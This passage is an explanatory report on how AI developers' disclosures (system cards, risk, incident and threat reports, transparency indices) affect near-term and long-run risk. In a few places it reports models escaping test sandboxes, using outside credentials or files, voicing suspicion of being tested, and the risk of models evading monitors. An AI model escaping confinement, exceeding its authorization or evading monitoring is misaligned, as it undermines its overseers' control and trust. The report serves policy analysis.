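# Near-term and long-run effects of AI developers' transparency and disclosure

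## What AI developers disclose and how disclosure could change risk

AI developers usually release a new model with a document describing its test results and known weaknesses. Between releases, they publish safety policies, accounts of accidents, and descriptions of people and governments that misused their products. People in the field call this transparency or disclosure. Much of it began voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of it.

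Disclosure could make AI safer in two ways that differ mainly in speed. A published fact may change what people do with the model now in use. For example, a customer might add a check, the developer might tighten a filter, or a government might restrict access. Or the fact may have little effect on that model but still influence the laws, professional norms and technical knowledge that shape models built years later. Judging between these possibilities requires some knowledge of what developers publish, who reads it and what those readers could do in response.

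### The documents around one release

On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic released one language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. Anthropic has since released successors to both, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the September release is a useful example here because most types of disclosure document relate to it.

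The oldest type of disclosure is the *model card*, a short document published with a model and describing the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Many developers follow a template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Model cards are mainly for prospective users, but regulators can use them as a starting point.

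NTIA used the term *system card* for a document about a whole product, often several models working together. Frontier AI developers now use it for a long report, published at a release, on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes system cards too, and sometimes extends an existing card to cover a related model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings that range from conversations with users under 18 to whether the model cheats when testers plant an opportunity. Because the topics vary so much, the documents have a mixed readership. Their completeness also varies between companies.

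A system card makes sense only alongside a *safety framework*, the developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework ahead of any particular release and revises it occasionally. Its intended readers are the staff who apply it and outsiders who want to hold the company to it. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025, *Transparency Hub*). By 2025 the practice had spread, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework that year.

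A *capability threshold* is the level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it is not certain that the model has, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. OpenAI applied its own framework on the same day. It concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

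Anthropic also publishes a *risk report*, which covers all its models at once and weighs their capabilities against the company's protections. The report comes out every three to six months, while a system card accompanies each release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and describes the situation as of July 15. Anthropic redacts the public version. In a pilot edition, Anthropic (2025) explained that some passages would help people misuse the models and that others would expose commercial information without enough public benefit. Anthropic shows more to selected outsiders. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, drew on five passages missing from the public text of the February 2026 edition, a draft of Anthropic's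 internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

An *incident report* is a developer's account, given to the public or to a government, of a harmful or unauthorized event involving a model. Incident reports follow events rather than a schedule, and they may be part of another document. For example, Anthropic reported in the September system card that, during a test by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment that confines a model under test) and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity.

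In a *threat report*, a developer describes misuse of its models that it has detected. Anthropic published one in September 2026. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes some of its cases, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic's report is intended for governments, cybersecurity teams and other AI developers, who can look for similar operations on their own systems.

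### What "near-term" means

Writers on AI sometimes use "near-term risk" to mean harm that will occur soon. Often they use it to mean the kinds of harm people have already seen, such as fraud, biased decisions and hacking, as opposed to catastrophe. Allison-Hope and Wallace lean toward this second usage when they contrast the real cases in Anthropic's threat report with talk of existential risk. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction, without using the term, between frontier risks that already produce documented harm and those that remain more uncertain but could be severe.

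Whether a harm is catastrophic or familiar does not determine how soon it, or the benefit of reducing it, would arrive. Anthropic accepts that a model its customers already use may be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If someone did that next spring, the harm would be both catastrophic and near-term. If a legislature responded to a system card's results on political bias by setting a standard that took effect in 2030, the benefit would arrive late, even though bias is a familiar harm. The September card covers both types of harm, with chapters on weapons, self-harm, election integrity and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model).

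A *near-term effect* is a change in risk within about a year of the disclosure, whatever the kind of harm. A *long-run effect* comes later, through laws, norms, institutions or knowledge that govern future models. The boundary is rough. A year is about as long as the disclosed model or its close successors stay in use, though at the present pace they may be replaced sooner. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. By November, a warning in the June card described a model two versions old. To reduce risk in the near term, a response to a disclosure has to come quickly or carry over to the model's successors.

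### The response chain

A fact on a page does not reduce harm until somebody reads it, understands what it implies and does something different, and until that action does some good. These steps make up the *response chain*. Because each step depends on the one before, the shares multiply:

*fall in total harm = share who read × share of those who find and understand the fact × share of those who act × cut in harm from the action*

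Anthropic reported in the September card that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. A firm that builds an office assistant on Fable 5.1 could respond by adding its own check on who may approve a payment.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of the firms that deploy the model read the card, half of those readers find the relevant fact, 20% of the firms that find it change what they do, and the change cuts their harm by 30%. Total harm falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. Now suppose the same disclosure has a 10% chance of making Anthropic apply that fix for everyone. The expected fall is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

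A small chance that the developer responds is therefore worth five times as much as a modest response among deployers, because the developer's fix also protects the customers of the 80% of firms that never opened the card. With the other figures unchanged, the deployers' responses would add up to 3% only if every deployer read the card. The two options would also be equal if the chance of moving the developer fell to 2%.

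The 0.6% is a small gain spread over many firms, while the 3% is an average of two very different outcomes. Nine times in ten the developer does nothing, and one time in ten harm falls by 30%. Someone who studies a single disclosure will therefore probably see no response from the developer, even if these invented figures are right.

The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that harm is spread evenly across deployers. The true figure is below 0.6% if careful firms read the system cards and careless ones cause most of the harm. It is above 0.6% if a few large firms account for most of the use and employ people to read the cards. The last term can be negative, because describing a weakness also helps attackers, which is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions.

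### Who could respond

Five groups could lower risk by acting on what a developer publishes: users, the developer itself, outside reviewers, peers and defenders, and governments. Each has different decisions to make. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have professional ties to the Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations, borrow a test from financial reporting that treats information as material if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. They argue that benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a policymaker.

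Users include downstream developers who build products on someone else's model. There are many of them, and each controls only a small share of the harm. Many lack the time or training to read and understand a technical document. NTIA found in 2024 that cards without a common format put a heavy burden on this group, and that burden would lower the second term in the chain.

A developer already knows what is in its own model card, so if publishing the card changes the developer's conduct, the cause must be other people's reactions, the expectation of those reactions, or the discipline of having to put its case in writing.

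Outside reviewers supply some of that reaction, sometimes within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads system cards closely, published his review of the Claude 5.2 card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), two days after the release. He agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2, but objected to its decision on a different threshold, which concerns AI systems that could dramatically speed up research, including research on AI itself. In the September card, Anthropic had said it was below that threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz pointed to a METR estimate, only days old, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A disagreement this specific requires a published threshold and a published number, and it lowers risk only if Anthropic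 or a government acts on it.

Disclosure can affect risk in the fewest steps when it reaches other AI developers and security teams. They read threat reports as part of their jobs and can act on a described attack method without persuading anyone else.

Governments can respond to disclosures by questioning developers or restricting access to models. After Anthropic disclosed incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026, US Rep. Casar's office sent the company questions, then a follow-up letter listing what it had failed to answer fully. This included which models and what period the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's review covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request. The government had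 earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. But governments also learn about models from their own tests and from private briefings, so a restriction that follows a system card is weak evidence that the card prompted it.

### The problem of attribution

More generally, the fact that a developer discloses a safeguard does not show that disclosure caused it. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI explains that it adjusted the model's refusals after it saw a decline in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). OpenAI tested and repaired the model before it told the public about either step. Its decision to withhold an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, looks similar. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports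 that the company announced in September that it had withheld the model because it was not good enough at staying within its authorization.

The invented 10% in the example must therefore be the amount that disclosure *adds* to the chance of a fix. If the developer had a 40% chance of making the fix without publishing and a 50% chance after publishing, disclosure would add 10 percentage points, and the expected fall in harm would be 3%. An observer who credited disclosure with every fix would use the full 50% and wrongly get 15%.

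The dates of a fix and its disclosure sometimes show whether public reaction prompted the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's defenses that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap on August 14, 2026, four months after it had closed, so public reaction cannot have closed it. But the expectation of having to publish might have led Anthropic to close it, because a company that knows it must describe its safeguards in August has a reason to inspect them in April. A simple comparison of before and after publication would miss that effect.

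A change that comes just after publication is more suggestive. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, described a safeguard that would make the model less useful for building frontier language models and would be invisible to users. By June 11, Anthropic (2026) had changed how the safeguard behaved and rewritten the description. The short gap makes it plausible that the company was responding to readers, though the dates alone cannot establish this. A quick response also may not lower risk, since readers may object to a safeguard because it gets in their way.

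The effect of disclosure is even harder to isolate when several things change at once. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Between the releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed its incidents and Congress asked questions. Public pressure may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic knew of the incidents before the public did and had its own reasons to train against such behavior. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models, except its twin, to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so part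 of the decline may not carry over to ordinary use.

Better evidence could come from records of the decision and from comparisons between developers. A changelog that gives the reason for a change, an internal memo or sworn testimony can show whether staff acted on a reader's complaint or on their own test results. If a law required some developers to publish their jailbreak results but exempted similar developers, researchers could measure the change in each group's safeguards over the same period and subtract the exempt group's change from the other's. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. It can also capture fixes made in anticipation of the requirement if measurement starts when companies learn of it.

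A researcher could test whether the warning about unverifiable authorization changes what deployers do by sending it to a random half of the firms that use a model and counting how many in each half add a check. To learn whether the checks reduce harm, the researcher would also need a count of losses from a source other than the disclosures, because a company that starts reporting its incidents will appear to have more of them.

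## What companies choose to publish and what they leave out

The response chain begins with a published fact, and the developer usually decides which facts to publish. What developers publish only partly fits an old argument in economics that competition should push companies to disclose nearly everything they know about their products, good or bad, because customers will suspect a company that keeps quiet. If that argument fully held for AI, compulsory disclosure would add little.

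### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), set out the argument economists now call *unravelling*. Suppose many firms sell AI models, each with a safety score that only its maker knows. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every firm wants readers to think well of its model. It can publish its true score or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false one.

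If all the firms kept quiet, readers would guess that each had the average score, 50. Every firm above 50 would then gain by publishing; one with a score of 90 would raise readers' estimate of it by 40 points. The firms still silent would have scores between 0 and 50, so readers would lower their guess to 25. A firm with a score of 40, which had benefited from silence when the guess was 50, would now publish too. The guess would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and firms would keep publishing until only the worst one was silent.

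This result needs publishing to be free. Suppose instead that it costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points, because the figures help a rival or invite a lawsuit. Call *t* the score at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and silence. The silent firms run from 0 to *t*, so readers who reason correctly give them *t*/2. Publishing is worth *t* − 10 to the firm at the cutoff, and therefore

*t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20*

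Firms below 20 do not disclose. Readers correctly assume that these firms average 10, but cannot tell a firm with a 2 from one with an 18.

The result also needs every reader to draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the readers always take silence to mean 50. The other half still guess *t*/2. A silent firm then gets the average of the two guesses, 25 + *t*/4, and the cutoff is

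*t = 25 + t/4, which gives t ≈ 33*

A third of the firms now publish nothing. Their true average is about 17, so the trusting half of the readers overrate them by 33 points. This is worse for safety than the silence caused by publishing costs, because some customers will use a weak model without the checks they would have added had they known it was weak. If publishing also costs 10 points, the two problems together raise the cutoff for publishing to about 47.

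In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are suspicious enough when information is withheld. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for being accurate, and the player with the secret earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to show high numbers and withhold low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when they were shown nothing, and the players with the secret expected this, so hiding a low number increased their earnings. Guessers became more skeptical after repeated feedback about the numbers they had not seen.

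Buyers of AI models get little feedback of that kind. A customer whose supplier publishes nothing about resistance to jailbreaks may never learn the true figure, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time an outsider measures it. The laboratory game was also much simpler than real disclosure. Its players could see when the other side had withheld a number, but a reader of a 200-page system card has to notice that a topic is missing. Excess trust is probably more common among ordinary readers of AI documents than it was among the players, though professional buyers with a checklist may do better.

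### What developers publish

The most detailed record of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the base for many products.) The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. The questions cover the data, labor and computing power used to build the model; the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and its distribution, usage rules and effects on society. Two researchers score every answer separately, and the company can contest the result before publication.

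*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the models that were their flagships in May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The average score was 40 out of 100 in this edition, published in December 2025, compared with 58 in May 2024 and 37 in October 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition so far. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, got 72, and xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46.

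IBM met all 34 criteria for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral met none. A gap this wide is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies must disclose to survive in the market. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities explain more about how much it discloses than industry-wide pressure does.

One pattern fits the theory. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask questions and to distrust a supplier that won't answer them. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. IBM may also have had less to lose by being open. It said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, and the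 companies thought to use the most computing power tend to disclose the least about it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, reports that nearly the whole industry is opaque about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society. Companies earned 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data and 26% on computing. They have reason to keep quiet about data because of copyright lawsuits and about computing because of competition.

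Companies scored 25% on disclosing information about use, the gap that matters most for judging whether disclosure reduces harm. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Without those figures, an outsider who learns of 50 fraud cases involving one model and 100 involving another cannot tell which is riskier per user, or whether a fix reduced the rate.

Companies were also more willing to describe what their models can do than what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published tests of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from the model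 having seen the answers.

The total score is a poor measure of safety disclosure because a question about water use counts as much as one about testing for risks before release. OpenAI scored 35 overall, about half of Writer's 72. But OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on safeguards, compared with Writer's 40% on each, so a customer worried about misuse would have learned more from OpenAI.

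### What asking for information achieved

For the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched the internet for what companies had already published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 questions but asked 19 developers to answer them in a report, and 14 agreed. On average, they disclosed information relevant to 16.6 questions that had not been public before, which raised the 2024 average score by 14.2 points, from about 44 to 58.

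Many companies had been withholding facts that they could release within a few months of being asked. Publishing those facts, at least, cannot have been very burdensome. The companies more likely stayed silent because few people had noticed or held it against them.

Bommasani and colleagues had no comparable group of companies that they scored without asking for a report, so the result does not show that the public ranking produced the disclosures. They did compare eight developers that they had ranked in 2023 with six that were new to the index, and the newcomers scored only one point lower on average. Having been ranked before therefore made little visible difference, and the request for a report may have prompted most of the disclosures. The comparison could slightly understate the effect of the ranking, because companies that release their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained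 model) for anyone to download tend to score higher, and three of the six newcomers did so, compared with three of the other eight.

Companies also disclosed easy, low-risk information first. Several simply clarified that they had used no outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content, and its score rose by one point. The average score for access to training data, where openness could lead to a lawsuit, fell from 20% to 7%.

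Cooperation fell in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies approached that year agreed to submit reports, or 30%, down from 74%. One company that refused said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A request backed by a ranking worked well on willing companies, but they could stop taking part at any time.

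### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real

The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the 2024 one. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were unchanged. The researchers also tightened some standards. A company could once earn a point by stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

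The set of companies in the index also changed. Some high scorers from 2024 left, including the group behind the StarCoder model, which had scored 85, and all four newcomers finished in the bottom half. The method changed too, because the researchers had to write reports for six companies that did not submit their own. Those reports received about half the score of the company-written ones, partly because a company can disclose new information in its own report.

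Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them also appear in the first:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
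| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |

The average for these nine companies fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points compared with the headline 17. For the seven that wrote their own reports in both years, it fell only from 56 to 54. Much of the headline drop therefore comes from changes in which companies took part and who wrote their reports.

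Even so, transparency declined. Five of the seven companies scored lower, and large gains at IBM and Writer hold up the average. That average also excludes companies that became less transparent by no longer submitting reports. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published a year earlier. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company's reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and when it warns, suspends or bans a user, but the card for o3 had far less on the subject.

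The index does not appear to have a 2026 edition yet. As late as October 13, 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented the 2025 scores as current. Some citations are dated 2026 because Wan and colleagues republished the 2025 paper in a journal that year. Without a newer edition, the index cannot yet show whether recent laws have changed what companies publish. The index's team expected the European requirement to publish a summary of training data to raise scores in an area that had been opaque in three editions.

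### Promises without a way to check them

Companies may also promise a government that they will act safely and then publish little about whether they did. In 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on managing AI risks, which 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had made public. Scores were lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% on this commitment, including Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir.

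A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company could guard its weights well without saying so, and silence about security is easy to excuse. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on how the White House designed the commitments. Nobody had the job of monitoring companies' actions or reporting them to the public. The wording was often too vague to show what would count as compliance, and some promises made little sense for some of the companies that signed them.

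Some of the secrecy was unnecessary. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described how they prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies covered different companies, so the earlier figure of five in 16 is not directly comparable. But Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they decline to answer other questions, both answered this one, apparently because they judged that a general description would not help an attacker much.

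A company can describe a protection without having a good one. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies' safety practices, gave none of the companies it rated more than a C+.

### Models in use before their cards appear

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public, but their own staff start using the model earlier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its employees used a Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Documentation can also come after the public release. According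 to Stanford HAI, Google was so late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Internal use of a model carries risks that customer use does not. A model that helps with AI research may have access to the company's code, training data and model weights. If it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. A model card published at release comes too late for outsiders to help prevent this damage, which could already have passed into the next model.

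Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about models that do this kind of privileged work, whether or not the public can also use them. Their questions about capabilities cover how the model relates to the company's public models, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses. Questions about use include which tasks the model performs, whether it works for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also ask about safeguards, including whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, and about governance, including which internal uses the company forbids and roughly how many employees have access.

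Under one proposal, developers would publish benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Disclosure would then no longer depend on when a model is released. Anthropic's periodic risk reports already do this to some extent. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also touch on internal use, but neither specifies which facts companies should make public.

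Releasing some of this information would carry risks. A rival could learn of a new model months before launch, or see that a competitor had moved its computing toward automated research and hurry to do the same. A description of the monitoring system could help an attacker, or the monitored model itself, evade it. The proposed solution is to give the public a summary, perhaps after a short delay, with ratios in place of raw computing figures. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details under confidentiality agreements.

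The case that these measures would reduce risk rests mainly on reasoning. The paper cites David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence for giving a skilled outsider access but weaker evidence for publishing a summary, because Rein found the flaws through his access rather than from a public document.

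### The penalty on candor

Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting still carries some risk for a company, because a regulator may dislike the internal practices it reads about. They answer that finding a dangerous practice is in the company's own interest, because it can then correct the practice before an accident. This is a good reason for a company to look for problems, but not a reason to tell anyone what it found.

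Disclosing problems can leave a developer worse off than a competitor that never looked for them. After Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed the incidents it found, it had to answer questions from Congress. A developer that had not read its logs would have had no incidents to explain. Wan and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their index contains few risk results. Publishing a high capability score helps sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help a customer sue if they are harmed.

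Readers need not be naive for this penalty to arise. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can fail when readers do not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Take the firms with scores from 0 to 100 again, with free publishing and readers who reason correctly, but suppose that half the firms have never tested their models. An untested firm has to be silent, and its score is 50 on average. Tested firms with poor results can now hide among the untested ones. For every 100 firms, the silent pool contains 50 untested firms averaging 50 and 0.5*t* tested firms averaging *t*/2. The cutoff is the average of that pool:

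*t = (50 × 50 + 0.5t × t/2) / (50 + 0.5t), which gives t ≈ 41*

If a firm tests its model, finds a score of 30 and reports it, readers rate the model at 30. If the firm had withheld the result or never run the test, they would have rated it at 41. The firm's honesty lowers the rating by 11 points, even though every reader is judging sensibly.

The most direct remedy is to require every company to test, so that none can hide a bad result by claiming it never tested. If only a tenth of companies were untested, the cutoff would fall from 41 to about 24, and if all of them had to test, it would fall to zero. Requiring companies to publish all their test results without requiring any tests could backfire, because a company that suspected a weakness could avoid reporting it by not testing for it.

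A common format could make missing tests easier to see. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of a high-impact model would complete in machine-readable form. Documents now vary so much that an absent topic rarely stands out. Among 100 model cards on Hugging Face, for instance, they found 97 different section names for usage information. An empty box for jailbreak tests would be much easier to notice, and a buyer could compare it with the same box on a competitor's form. In the earlier example, reducing the share of trusting readers from half to a tenth would lower the cutoff from 33 to about 9. The form would do less to address liability, and companies could still give vague answers.

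Graders can also stop penalizing companies for disclosing bad results. The transparency index awards the same point for a poor safety result as for a good one. In 2025 it also began to accept a company's admission that it lacks certain information, provided the company names the supplier or partner who has it. This protects the company's score, but customers and journalists will still react to a poor result.

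Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids much of that reaction, which makes it easier for developers to be candid, but fewer people can respond to what they disclose. If Anthropic had told only a government that Mythos 5.1 was more willing to accept unverifiable claims of authorization, the firm building an office assistant would not have known to add a check on payments. Confidentiality makes more sense for a weakness that only the developer can fix, especially if publishing it would help attackers, than for one that customers could guard against themselves.

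## Model cards and the choices of downstream developers and users

A firm building an office assistant can guard against a model's weakness only if someone there learns of it in time. The firm compares a few models, reads about the promising ones, selects one, configures it, and restricts what its own customers can do with it. A model card could change any of these decisions. Researchers have mostly studied selection, because Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, publishes download counts. They know much less about whether reading a card leads anyone to configure or restrict a model differently.

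### How people find and compare models

Word of mouth can influence the choice of a model more than documentation does. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. Seven relied mainly on peers' recommendations when they chose a model, and one estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. One participant consulted a vendor's technical documentation to find a model for analyzing video.

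All eight interviewees were students or postdocs, and the interviews were not about model cards, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people read cards. They suggest, however, that a count of readers could understate a card's reach. If one person in a lab reads a card and nine colleagues copy her choice, the card has influenced ten decisions. But her colleagues may not hear about the card's warnings, since "this one is good at video" is easier to pass along than a list of limitations.

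Other people choose by trying the models. In *CIAO* (2026), a team choosing a model to write software documentation ran four models on three code repositories, discussed the results in focus groups and chose GPT-5, whose output was the most accurate and contained less speculation. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) considered only models that could run on the researchers' own server, because the material had to stay private. It then narrowed the list by model type, the length of text a model could process and the hardware it needed. A model card can supply facts like these, but the *CIAO* team's evidence about errors came from its own trial.

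Companies may behave differently from researchers. A bank that buys a model has lawyers and a security team, and it may be able to demand documents the public never sees. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on leaderboards, but the works they cite mostly concern methods of ranking models, not purchasing. A more direct test would compare what buyers ask for and put in their contracts before and after a model card reveals a weakness.

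### Adding cards to 42 models

An early experiment, reported in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a better card changes how many people select a model. It used 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later.

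For comparison, the researchers randomly chose 92 models of similar age and popularity with equally thin documentation, and left their cards unchanged. They recorded weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after the uploads. Because some models had far more downloads than others, they divided each model's weekly figure by its own average before the uploads. A value of 1.10 means 10% more downloads than that average.

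They then used difference-in-differences, with this equation:

*downloads = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after)*

"Treated" is 1 for a model that received a new card and 0 for a control. "After" is 1 for the weeks following the upload and 0 for the weeks before. The division gives both groups a starting average of 1, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. β₂ is the change in the control group, which reflects anything that affected all the models. β₃ is the extra change in the treated group, which estimates the cards' effect.

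In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, a difference of −0.2 percentage points, or practically zero. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the controls did not change significantly.

These results are hard to reconcile. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were looking for models. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday. The second batch was also small enough that a few models becoming popular by chance that month could explain much of the rise.

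The estimated effect depends heavily on how one combines the batches. If all 42 models count equally, downloads of the models with new cards rose by about 12%. If each batch is weighted by the precision of its estimate, the rise was only about 3%, because the first batch gave a much more precise result. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomized studies. Those studies would also need to vary the contents of the cards, because each model in this experiment received a whole card, so the effect of instructions cannot be separated from the effect of warnings.

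Download counts also don't measure harm, because the same rise in downloads can accompany either less dangerous use or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people download a model each week, and 100 of them plan to use it for medical advice, which it is unfit to give. A new model card's clear instructions attract 200 more ordinary users, and its warning deters 60 of the medical users. Downloads rise by 14%, and dangerous use falls by 60%. If a different card instead attracts 100 more ordinary users and 40 more medical users, downloads still rise by 14%, but dangerous use rises by 40%.

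### Longer cards and missing warnings

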